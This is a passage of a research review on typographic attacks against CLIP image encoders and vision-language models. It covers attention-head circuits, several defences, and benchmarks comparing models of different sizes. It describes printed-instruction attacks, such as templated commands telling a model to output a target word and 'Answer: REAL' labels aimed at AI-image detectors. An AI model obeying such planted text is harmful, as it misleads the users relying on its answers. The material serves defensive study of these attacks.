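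In ViT-B, a few heads score more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them are in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy rises steeply only after the layers that contain them. Because the text was always at the bottom of the picture, a head that favours the bottom of every picture would also score highly, so a high score does not prove that a head responds to text.

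The top-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6, responds to text. It puts more weight on the patches when a picture has an added word, and otherwise leaves more of its weight on the CLS token. In a random pair of pictures, one with an added word and one without, the picture with the word has the higher patch weight about 89% of the time. Some ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures also produced high patch weights, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags when they looked through them.

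The score only decides the order in which the team tried the heads. The selection itself is a greedy search, meaning that it adds one head at a time and never reconsiders:

1. Rank all heads by score and start with an empty set.
2. Switch off the next head together with those already in the set, and measure accuracy on plain ImageNet-100 and on the version with printed words.
3. If accuracy on the printed-word version does not rise, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
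4. If accuracy on the plain version is now at least one percentage point below the unaltered encoder's, stop without adding the head.
5. Otherwise add the head to the set and return to step 2.

Switching a head off sets its contribution to the CLS token to zero, but the head still moves information among the patches. The heads that the search selects form the typographic circuit. Because the search stops at the first head that lowers accuracy too much when switched off, it may miss heads further down the list that could be switched off safely, and a different set might work equally well.

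### Results at five sizes

The table gives the size of each circuit and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the team switched it off. The sticky-note images are the 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues.

| Encoder | Heads off | Share of heads | ImageNet-100, printed words | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | PAINT | Plain ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 5.6% | +19.9 | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.6 | +0.6 |
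| ViT-L/14 | 29 | 10.1% | +20.3 | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 24 | 6.2% | +21.3 | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 | −0.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 29 | 6.0% | +22.1 | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26 | 4.5% | +16.7 | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 | −0.3 |

Every encoder became harder to mislead on every set, including the photographs of real notes, although the search had used only digitally printed words. Object recognition became only slightly worse. On plain photographs of food and aircraft, the largest losses were 1.2 and 1.7 points, both for ViT-L.

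The shares of heads are based on totals that work out to 12 heads per layer for every encoder. That is right for ViT-B, but OpenCLIP's configurations give the four larger encoders 16 heads per layer. With 16, the shares would be 7.6%, 4.7%, 4.5% and 3.4% from L to bigG, so the circuits are small under either count.

Switching off the circuit removes only part of the printed word's effect. On ImageNet-100, it recovered 72% or 73% of the accuracy drop in four encoders and 60% in g/14. Blurring the text in the picture, which leaves the encoder unchanged, did better at every size, by 1.7 points for B/16 and 10.8 for g/14. Combining the two was no better than blurring alone. Some of the word's influence must therefore reach the CLS token by routes outside the selected heads, most of all in g/14.

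### Turning the circuit up and down

Removing a part of a network can damage it in ways unrelated to that part's function. The *Dyslexify* team therefore ran a second test that adjusts the heads gradually. They fixed the weight that the CLS token gives to itself at a chosen value $\alpha$ in every circuit head and rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the remainder:

$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell}=\left[\;\alpha,\;\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}_{i,\ell}}{\lVert A^{*}_{i,\ell}\rVert}\;\right]$$

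The norm is the sum of the patch weights. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the CLS token, 0.1 to one patch and 0.3 to another. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 changes the patch weights to 0.15 and 0.45, so the head copies more from both patches in the same ratio. At $\alpha=1$ it copies nothing from the patches.

The team varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 on ImageNet-100 pictures with printed words. As predicted, raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack and lowering it made the attack stronger. This is better evidence than the probes, which show only that the CLS token contains the word, because here they changed how much these heads copy from the patches and saw the encoder's answers change.

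### A classifier for skin lesions

The team also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a skin lesion classifier built from an OpenCLIP ViT-L. They added misleading labels to the images and searched for a new circuit using ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs that they sorted into benign and malignant.

| Test set | Clean images | With misleading text | With misleading text, circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
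| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On ISIC2019, which has two classes, the text pushed accuracy close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The defence worked well on the first two sets. On HAM10k, switching off the circuit raised accuracy under attack by 4.9 points, but it also raised accuracy on clean images by 4.5 points, so the drop caused by the text hardly changed. The model evidently became slightly better at classifying those images without becoming much harder to mislead.

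### Separating words from objects in the image vector

In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues tried to separate reading from object recognition without changing any of the network's layers. They trained a matrix to project the 512-dimensional output vectors of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 onto fewer dimensions. For the "forget to spell" version, training rewarded matches between a photograph and its class name and penalised matches between a photograph and a word printed on it. Another term kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so that it could rotate the space and drop dimensions but not stretch it. Without that term, ImageNet accuracy fell to 13%.

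The version with 256 dimensions almost eliminated reading. Accuracy at matching pictures of text to the right strings fell from 76.3% to 1.4% for real words and from 61.9% to 0.1% for nonsense strings. Accuracy on the sticky notes rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, a much larger drop than switching off heads caused.

The opposite projection, "learn to spell", separated the two abilities more cleanly. With 128 dimensions, it identified 67.7% of the words in IIIT5K from a list of 1,000, compared with 69.4% for the full vector. Similar projections classified less than 1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Reading therefore needs almost none of the information about objects, but removing reading makes object recognition somewhat worse. This fits the earlier finding that words and pictures share less than half of the image vector.

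The 69.4% comes from a base-sized OpenAI encoder with 32-pixel patches and is far above the 45% that *Dyslexify* reports for OpenCLIP's bigG on a list of the same length. The two studies may have worded the labels differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable. If the gap is real, better reading would help explain why OpenAI's encoders are so easy to mislead.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for individual directions in the model's activations that respond to written words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs rewrote the 768 activations in a layer of a ViT-B/32 using 49,152 features. They selected the features in the last layer that were markedly more active on ImageNet-100 pictures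 with printed words than on the plain pictures, and added features that pointed in similar directions. They then set all 495 of these features, about 1% of the dictionary, to zero.

Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on the sticky notes, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Switching off heads lowers ImageNet accuracy by a similar amount. This suggests that information about words is concentrated in a small part of the last layer too, at least in this encoder.

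### Retraining the weights or changing the labels

The next two methods leave the layers and dimensions as they are. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of scenes with wrong class names printed on them. They then mixed the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

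The researchers chose $\alpha$ (unrelated to the attention weight above) on held-out data so that accuracy improved on the attacked images without falling much on ImageNet. They called the method PAINT and tested it on their own photographs of real notes, which are now known by the same name. On those photographs, the accuracy of ViT-L/14 rose by 41 points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The fine-tuning data included none of the classes in the photographs.

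Ilharco's team, one of the few to comment on model size, observed that larger CLIP models are more susceptible to typographic attacks but also easier to patch. They compared OpenAI's B/32, B/16 and L/14 encoders, so smaller image patches may account for much of the difference in susceptibility, as in the sticky-note results for the same family.

They base their explanation for the easier patching on nine other tasks, such as recognising car models and digits. For each encoder, they calculated how far the best single mixture fell short of using a separate mixture for each task, and this shortfall was smaller in larger encoders. Fine-tuning also caused smaller changes in larger encoders' weights and in their internal representations of the same images. A larger network can apparently learn a correction with a smaller adjustment, which leaves more of its other abilities intact.

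Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the labels. They learned a single new word vector and inserted it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Both of CLIP's encoders stayed fixed. Training minimised

$$L=L_0+\lambda L_1,\qquad \lambda=3$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary classification loss on pictures with wrong words printed on them. $L_1$ measures how far the probabilities for clean pictures move when the prefix is present, which keeps the class names close to their usual meaning.

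This method rotates the label vectors. In the earlier clock example, the written word shifts the image vector toward the label "taxi". The prefix changes the difference between the two label vectors so that it points in a direction in which the writing shifts the image vector less. The method could not work if the word had erased the object from the image vector, because changing the labels cannot restore lost information.

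Azuma and Matsui compared the three approaches on ViT-B/32.

| Method | Ten ordinary datasets | Same datasets, wrong words printed | Three sets of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| Weight interpolation | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection lowers ordinary accuracy by 12 points here, twice the drop in its original ImageNet evaluation. Weight interpolation was best on printed words and worst on real photographs, so the fine-tuned encoder may have learned to discount the look of the printed text more than text in general. This comparison comes from the paper that proposed the prefix, which used its own fine-tuning images and a fixed mixture for the weight interpolation, so that method may be capable of better results.

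Joseph and colleagues combined the prefix with their feature suppression. On the sticky notes, the combination reached 88%, against 83% for the prefix alone and 79% for feature suppression alone. On RTA-100 and PAINT, it did no better than the stronger method alone. The label-side and image-side methods therefore seem to counter mostly the same effect.

### Finding the heads without labelled data

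Liu and colleagues proposed a faster way to find the heads in July 2026. The heads' outputs are vectors, and the researchers treated random directions in that space as stand-ins for unknown concepts. For a direction $u$, let $V_j(u)$ be the amount of that direction in what patch $j$ offers the head, and let $F_i(u)$ be the amount that token $i$ receives in total. The effect of raising the raw attention score $s_{i,j}$ from token $i$ to patch $j$ is

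$$\frac{\partial F_i(u)}{\partial s_{i,j}}=A_{i,j}\,\big(V_j(u)-F_i(u)\big)$$

The effect is large when the head already gives the patch a lot of weight and the patch carries more of the concept than the average that token $i$ receives. A patch that gets weight but carries no more of the concept than that average scores near zero, but the typographic attention score would count it in full. For each head, Liu's team compared the mean positive effect for patches with text with the mean for the other patches, averaging over many random directions. They flagged the heads that stood out from the rest of their layer and set $\alpha$ to 1 in them.

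The search took under a minute per encoder on one GPU and used 1,280 unlabelled pictures with added text. On ViT-H/14 it selected 15 heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. A stricter threshold selected only four heads in the 32-layer network but still achieved more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 66.5% with no loss on clean ImageNet-100 pictures.

The researchers searched only the last fifth of the layers, whereas the *Dyslexify* search in ViT-B began with a head in layer 6, about halfway through. Both methods still improved ViT-B by about 12 points on RTA-100. The word therefore probably reaches the CLS token through several heads at successive depths rather than through a single fixed set, and researchers can interrupt it in more than one place.

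### Does the circuit change with size?

ViT-B/16, the smallest of the five encoders, already has a typographic circuit. The accuracy drop must therefore grow from B to H or g because the written word gradually gains influence relative to the object, not because reading first appears at the larger sizes. Reading probably first appears earlier in training, since the briefly trained B/32 encoders in the DataComp series were unaffected by misleading notes, but none of these studies probed encoders at that stage.

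The number of heads in the circuit does not grow steadily with model size. It is 8 in B/16 and between 24 and 29 in the other four models, although bigG has about six times as many parameters as L/14. The accuracy gains from the defences don't follow size either. The table shows these gains on RTA-100, in percentage points, for three defences at all five sizes.

| Encoder | *Dyslexify* | Defense-Prefix | Liu and colleagues |
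|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 15.2 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 18.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 14.7 |

The two methods that alter heads help L/14 or H/14 most and bigG less. This roughly matches the accuracy drops, which are also largest for mid-sized encoders, and an encoder that loses less accuracy to a misleading word has less to regain. The prefix helps the two largest encoders least, both here and on the sticky notes, where its gain falls from 32 points for B/16 to under 2 for g/14 and bigG. On PAINT, however, its gain is largest for bigG.

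Much of this variation is probably noise in the search. Liu and colleagues reran the *Dyslexify* procedure with 1,280 pictures instead of the full ImageNet-100 training set. The original paper had reported that a much smaller random sample finds nearly the same heads, but in the rerun, accuracy on the sticky notes was 18 points lower for H/14 and 8 points higher for g/14. These differences between runs are as large as the differences between encoders, so five encoders cannot establish a trend.

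The arrangement of the heads may differ between encoders. In ViT-B/16, the heads that respond to text are spread fairly evenly over the second half of the network, while ViT-H/14 has a gap between layers 22 and 26 with hardly any. Liu's team compared only these two encoders in detail and suggests studying the gap further.

### Can an encoder resist misleading words and still read?

Switching off the circuit damages reading, as one would expect. The *Dyslexify* team tested this on IIIT5K, with its small and medium lexicons.

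| Encoder | Small lexicon, circuit off | Points lost | Medium lexicon, circuit off | Points lost | Share of medium score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 25.0% | 30.5 | 11.4% | 17.9 | 61% |
| ViT-L/14 | 35.5% | 30.3 | 15.3% | 20.5 | 57% |
| ViT-H/14 | 51.3% | 12.2 | 26.4% | 8.6 | 25% |
| ViT-g/14 | 51.4% | 13.7 | 27.3% | 10.0 | 27% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 54.5% | 20.4 | 29.4% | 15.7 | 35% |

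The three largest encoders lost less reading ability for the robustness they gained. Switching off the circuit recovered about 72% of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-100 in both B/16 and H/14, but B/16 lost 61% of its medium-lexicon score and H/14 only 25%. Patch size cannot fully explain the difference, because L/14 has the same patches as H/14 and lost almost as much as B/16. Larger encoders may spread reading over more heads, so some reading ability remains when the most specialised heads are switched off. The search may also have stopped earlier in the larger encoders and left more reading heads in place.

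The comparison is weak because the IIIT5K words fill the picture, while the attacks add a small word to a scene. An encoder could lose the ability to recognise small words and still recognise large ones. The team recommends the altered encoders only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

Defense-Prefix and blurring both avoid the loss of reading ability. Defense-Prefix leaves the image vector unchanged, so a user can add the prefix to the labels when the task is to name an object and leave it out when the task is to read. With blurring, the user can likewise choose which pictures to blur. But blurring requires running a text detector on every picture, and at every size the prefix gained less on RTA-100 than switching off heads did. An encoder can therefore become more robust without losing its ability to read, but something outside the encoder must specify the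 task.

Removing reading from the encoder is easiest when the encoder outputs a single summary vector. Generative vision-language models usually pass all the patch tokens to the language model, and the heads in the *Dyslexify* circuit still move text information among those tokens after the intervention. When Liu and colleagues completely silenced the text-related heads in the image encoders of seven such models, average accuracy under attack rose by less than 2 points in each.

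## Generative models of different sizes under misleading text

In a generative model such as LLaVA, a small projection network turns each of the encoder's patch vectors into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer from a single sequence that contains these vectors and the user's question.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, describe this stage as attention from the question to the image. In the usual notation,

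$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{\text{question}}\,K_{\text{image}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\text{image}}$$

The queries $Q$ come from the question, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the image patches, and $d$ is the dimension of a query vector. The softmax turns the match between each part of the question and each patch into a weight. Unlike a contrastive encoder, the model can therefore give more weight to the patches that show the clock when the question is about the object, and to the patches that contain the letters when it is about the writing.

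In the clock example, the object's lead $m$ and the word's shift $w$ depended on the picture, the encoder and the two labels. In a generative model they also depend on the question $q$ and the language model, and the model names the object when $m(q)>w(q)$. A larger language model might identify objects more securely, which raises $m$, or apply the question more strictly, which lowers $w$. But it might also piece together letters that a smaller model misses, or treat a printed sentence as an instruction, and either would raise $w$. The design of these models does not determine which effects are larger, and published tests have given conflicting results.

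### Sticky notes and the size of the language model

The results most favourable to larger models come from the SCAM photographs, where a sticky note beside an object has an unrelated word on it. Westerhoff and colleagues asked twelve generative models which entity each image depicts, offered the object and the written word as options (a) and (b), and told the models to reply with only a letter. Guessing would again score 50%. The table gives accuracy on the clean photographs and the drop, in percentage points, for the handwritten notes and for their printed copies.

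| Model | Clean photographs | Drop, handwritten | Drop, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 39.1 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 39.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 47.1 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3, 8B | 98.1% | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 27.9 | 24.2 |
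| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The five open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lose 39 to 59 points to the handwritten notes, and the four larger ones lose 11 to 28. (Llama 4 Scout has about 109 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.) Within LLaVA and Gemma 3, however, the improvement appears only at the largest size, where each family gains 27 to 31 points. LLaVA gains nothing between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 gets 8 points worse between 4 and 12 billion.

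The two older photograph sets show the same jump at the largest size. On RTA-100, accuracy with the misleading word present is 51%, 56% and 82% for the three LLaVA sizes, from smallest to largest, and 61%, 51% and 78% for Gemma 3. On PAINT, it is 54%, 55% and 89% for LLaVA and 50%, 45% and 81% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3's dip at 12 billion parameters is well outside sampling error on RTA-100, but the 5-point dip on PAINT, a much smaller set, could easily be chance. Three sizes per family are too few to tell whether the jump marks a threshold or just a difference between particular models.

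The difference between the 13- and 34-billion LLaVA models may not be due to size alone, because the smaller uses the language model Vicuna and the larger uses Yi, which comes from a different developer and was trained on different data. LLaVA-Llama-3 has 8 billion parameters and the same OpenAI encoder as the 7-billion LLaVA, but a different language model and training recipe. Its drop is almost 20 points larger, a difference about three quarters as large as the one between the 13- and 34-billion models. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters, yet it loses twice as many points as the 34-billion LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine robustness.

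Every model in the table chooses the object in more than 97% of the clean photographs, so even the small models can recognize the objects. A preference for one answer letter also cannot explain the drops in accuracy under misleading text, because it would have lowered accuracy on the clean photographs too.

### What the language model adds to the encoder

All the LLaVA models use the same encoder, OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14, so comparing them with that encoder alone isolates the language model's contribution. With zero-shot classification, the encoder picks the object in only 33.9% of the photographs with handwritten notes. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA picks it in 58.4% and the 34-billion-parameter one in 84.9%. Their language models recover roughly 40% and 78% of the accuracy the encoder loses to the notes, though LLaVA-Llama-3 recovers only 10%. The comparison is approximate because the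 encoder matches images to sentences, while LLaVA answers a multiple-choice question.

The 34-billion-parameter model can name the object in 85% of the photographs using this encoder, so the patch vectors must still contain enough information about the object in at least most of them. The smaller LLaVA models received the same kind of input and chose the written word in over 40% of cases. Their errors therefore come from how they weigh the object against the word, which a better language model could improve.

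Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the small LLaVA and Gemma 3 models inherit their weakness from vulnerable encoders, above all OpenAI's, but this explanation does not fit Gemma 3. All three sizes of Gemma 3 use a version of the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder, and SigLIP encoders are among the least vulnerable in the SCAM tests. The standard version of that encoder, tested alone, picks the object in 84% to 86% of the photographs with handwritten notes. Gemma 3 does so in 58% at 4 billion parameters, 52% at 12 billion and 82% at 27 billion. Google adapted the encoder for Gemma and runs it at a higher resolution, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the language stage seems to have added vulnerability to a fairly robust encoder, and only the largest model roughly matches the encoder's own accuracy.

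The encoders lost more accuracy to print than to handwriting, but the twelve generative models lost more to handwriting, an average of 27 points compared with 24 for print. On a typical generative model, only the handwritten note caused an error in 124 of the 1,162 photographs, and only the printed copy did in 96. Among accurate encoders, the counts were 18 and 154. Text that is easier to read therefore does not have a larger effect on models that include a language model. This may be because a clean typeface pasted onto a photograph looks added, but the study did not test this.

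### Reading better and resisting better

The larger LLaVA models did not become robust by reading less. Westerhoff and colleagues collected published scores for the LLaVA 1.6 family on three reading benchmarks. TextVQA consists of questions about text in photographs, OCR-VQA consists of questions about book covers, and OCRBench gives a total score across several reading tasks.

| Language model | TextVQA | OCR-VQA | OCRBench |
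|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B | 63.8% | 63.8% | 532 |
| Mistral, 7B | 65.2% | 61.2% | 531 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 65.3% | 60.7% | 531 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 66.9% | 65.3% | 537 |
| Yi, 34B | 69.3% | 66.3% | 574 |

The largest model has the best score on all three. Since the encoder is the same in every row, the gain must come from the language model, which can use context to guess a half-legible word. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA therefore belongs in the row with the hypothetical encoders that read well and still answer "clock". It reads only a few points better than the 13-billion model, but its accuracy drop is two thirds smaller, so most of the added robustness must come from something other than reading.

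Kimura and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with better reading ability were more susceptible to goal hijacking, in contrast to studies in which reading and robustness improve together. In goal hijacking, printed instructions direct the model to abandon the user's task and carry out another. This attack works only if the model can read a whole sentence and act on it, whereas a sticky note needs only one recognisable word.

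### Swapping LLaVA's encoder

If a vulnerable encoder were the main cause, replacing it with a more robust one should help. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with a ViT-L/14 from the CLIPA series in place of OpenAI's encoder. The two encoders have the same architecture and input size (336 pixels) but differ in training data and recipe. Training the LLaVA model took about 18 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

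| | OpenAI encoder | CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, drop with handwritten notes | 65.4 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA, clean photographs | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA, handwritten notes | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| LLaVA, drop with handwritten notes | 42.5 | 44.2 |
| LLaVA, drop with printed notes | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| LLaVA, RTA-100 | 48.3% | 47.3% |
| LLaVA, PAINT | 52.7% | 53.6% |

The encoder's 41-point advantage disappeared once a language model used its output. Scores on general benchmarks also fell, from 64.3 to 60.2 on MMBench, which tests many visual skills, and from 46.9 to 45.6 on TextVQA.

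The most likely explanation is that the CLIPA encoder's robustness was a property of its summary vector, whereas LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors. The patch vectors may contain the letters just as clearly in both encoders. This would also explain the small gain when Liu and colleagues silenced the text-related heads.

The experiment is too limited to show that encoders don't matter. It used one small language model and two encoders, and the training settings weren't tuned for the new encoder. The 7-point loss on clean photographs suggests that the new encoder and the language model were poorly matched in general. Westerhoff and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Malik and colleagues (2025), who gave LLaVA an encoder trained on deliberately disturbed images and found it considerably more robust to several attacks, including misleading text. But they also cite *Unveiling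 Typographic Deceptions* (2024), from Hao Cheng's group, among the papers that attribute the problem to how the model combines images and language and hold that the encoder works as intended. The LLaVA and Gemma results fit the second view better.

### A warning in the prompt

A user can warn a generative model about misleading text, but the warning may not help. When Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their question, accuracy still dropped by about as much. Cheng's group had argued in 2024 that more informative prompts can weaken these attacks.

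The sentence warns about typographic attacks but gives no instructions for handling them. It does not mention the sticky note or include a request to describe the object before choosing. It also relies on the model connecting the phrase "typographic attacks" with a handwritten word in a photograph. The failure is therefore evidence against this wording, but a plainer instruction might still work.

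SCAM doesn't test whether models can read the note, so a model that ignored all writing would get a perfect score. The reading benchmarks do test this, but with different pictures. RIO-Bench, by Waseda and colleagues, closes this gap by pairing a question about the object with one about the writing. A model that improves on the object question only by ignoring text would lose as much on the writing question.

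### Closed models of 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o lost less than 3 points to the handwritten notes and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, while GPT-4o mini lost 15, almost the same as the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts, but Westerhoff and colleagues presume that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are much larger than the open models and take the results as further evidence that size helps.

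The ordering of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is consistent with that interpretation, since the mini model is presumably smaller. But the closed models differ from the open ones in many ways, including their encoders, training data and any deliberate training against misleading text in images. Their small drops show that a commercial model could resist a sticky-note attack by 2024, but are weak evidence about why.

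### Printed instructions instead of wrong labels

Cheng and colleagues tested whether sentences printed on a picture, which they call typographic visual prompts, can control a model's answer. The clean set has 2,000 pictures, 500 each for questions about an object's category, its colour, the number of objects and the item that takes up the most space. They printed a sentence on each picture in the form "when asked about {subtask type}, just output {attack target}", where the target was a word such as "sorry" or "unknown". They varied the type size from 8 to 20 points, the opacity from 25% to 100%, and the position.

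An attack counted as successful only if the model's whole reply exactly matched the target word. This criterion is demanding because the model has to read the sentence, interpret it as a command, follow it instead of answering the user's question, and add nothing else. A model that gave a different wrong answer, or a full sentence containing the target, would count as resistant.

The attack success rate against LLaVA 1.6 in this test was almost zero at every size from 7 to 34 billion parameters, yet the same family lost 14 to 41 points to a single word on a sticky note. Most likely, LLaVA follows printed commands poorly, much as the briefly trained DataComp encoders probably read poorly.

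For models that can follow such a sentence, the attack generally worked better when the text was easier to read, with larger type or an opacity of 75% or 100%. A model's skill at reading and following instructions therefore contributes directly to its vulnerability to this attack. In the SCAM test, by contrast, the instruction to name the depicted entity comes only from the user.

### Real photograph or AI image?

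The clearest evidence against a general benefit of size comes from a different task. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, studied models that judge whether an image is a real photograph or AI-generated. They added text at the top of each image that pointed to the wrong answer, in four forms:

- a class label, such as "REAL"
- an instruction, such as "Answer: REAL"
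- a file path with a folder named "real" or "fake" in it
- a logo, from the photo agency Getty Images to suggest a real photograph or from Google's Gemini to suggest an AI image

The control text was two random words, such as "piano basket". The attack success rate is the share of images that a model judged correctly without the text and wrongly with it. Invalid or unfinished answers counted as failed attacks.

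An experiment on model size tested Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 100 real and 100 AI-generated images. Two specialised detectors had classified all 200 correctly, so these were probably not the hardest images. Without added text, the three models classified 140, 149 and 168 of them correctly. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

| Added text | Real to fake, 4B | 9B | 27B | Fake to real, 4B | 9B | 27B |
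|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 14 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| Class label | 57 | 90 | 89 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Instruction | 74 | 94 | 98 | 74 | 91 | 86 |
| File path | 87 | 99 | 100 | 38 | 30 | 36 |
| Logo | 53 | 76 | 74 | 64 | 29 | 40 |

Lee and colleagues report that one of the two larger models has the highest rate in seven of the ten comparisons. Most of the increase occurs between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the step to 27 billion changes little. Two of the seven are at best weak evidence that larger models are more easily misled. One is the random-word control. The other is the class label on AI images, where the differences between the rates of 60%, 65% and 66% are well within sampling error because the smallest model had judged only 50 AI images correctly.

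Part of the pattern also comes from a change in the models' default answer. The 4-billion model recognised 90 of the real photographs but only 50 of the AI images, so it tended to default to "real". The 27-billion model recognised 80 of the real photographs and 88 of the AI images, so it leaned slightly toward "fake". A model that favours "real" is harder to mislead into answering "fake" and easier to mislead into answering "real". Even if the text influences every model equally, attacks should succeed more often on real photographs and less often on AI images as this preference fades with size, much as they do in the logo results.

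Averaging the two directions removes most of this effect. The average success rate goes from 58% to 78% to 77% for the class label and from 74% to 92% to 92% for the instruction. It rises only from 62% to 65% to 68% for the file path, stays between 52% and 59% for the logo, and stays at 14% or 15% for random words. The larger models are clearly easier to mislead with text that states the answer outright, but only slightly easier, or no easier, with text that merely hints at it. The flat result for random words indicates that the presence of letters alone does not disturb larger models more.

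### How the measure changes the trend

SCAM's accuracy drop is roughly the attack success rate multiplied by clean accuracy, so at the same success rate, a model with higher clean accuracy has a larger drop. On the 200 images, the class label reduced the number of correct answers by 81, 118 and 129 for the three Qwen3.5 models, from smallest to largest. The instruction reduced it by 104, 138 and 154, the file path by 97, 102 and 112, and the logo by 80, 82 and 94. The drop grows with model size for every type of text, even the logo, whose average success rate did not grow with size.

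The smallest model also kept more correct answers than the others under two of the attacks. With a class label on the image, it kept 59 of its original correct answers, against 31 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 39 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The largest model kept the most with a file path (56) or a logo (74).

However, the choice of measure cannot explain why SCAM and the detector study disagree. Clean accuracy in SCAM is between 97% and 99.5% for every generative model, so dividing the accuracy drop by it changes little. LLaVA's drop of 14.1 points at 34 billion parameters corresponds to an attack success rate of about 14.3%, which is still an improvement over the smaller models.

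### Reasoning before answering

Some recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues compared the reasoning and direct modes of three models on two sets of images, with four types of misleading text in both directions. The attack succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of the 48 comparisons, even though reasoning could give a model room to notice that the text and the picture conflict.

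The increases are large for two of the models. On images from the Ivy-Fake dataset, a printed instruction turned 35% of Qwen3.8's correct verdicts on real photographs into errors in direct mode and 92% with reasoning. For BusterX++, a specialised detector, the figures are 55% and 92%. The third model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, shows little increase. Three of its comparisons count toward the 42 with differences of less than a tenth of a point, such as 92.97% against 92.98%.

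All six exceptions come from Qwen3.8 and GLM. On AI-generated images from the GenImage dataset, Qwen3.8 was harder to mislead with a class label, a file path or a logo when it used reasoning. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the model, the images and the direction of the attack, but reasoning seldom protects against misleading text.

Reasoning also made Qwen3.8 worse at judging real photographs. Its clean accuracy on them in Ivy-Fake fell from 93% to 77%, and random words misled it on 25% of the real photographs it had judged correctly, up from 16%. Some of the added vulnerability therefore comes from less secure verdicts, with a smaller $m$. But the rate rose by only 9 points for random words, compared with 57 points for the instruction.

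In the examples that Lee and colleagues show, the model sometimes cites the misleading text in its written reasoning as part of its evidence for the wrong verdict. They do not claim to know why reasoning has this effect. A plausible mechanism is that once the model writes a sentence such as "the file path indicates a generated image", it uses that sentence in producing its conclusion. The word from the picture would then affect the conclusion both through the patch vectors and through the model's own statement.

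Lee and colleagues ran all three Qwen3.5 models in reasoning mode, while SCAM's prompt required a single-letter answer. This difference matters when comparing models by size, because reasoning may amplify whatever a larger model does with text. A trend that appears with reasoning may therefore not appear without it.

### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5

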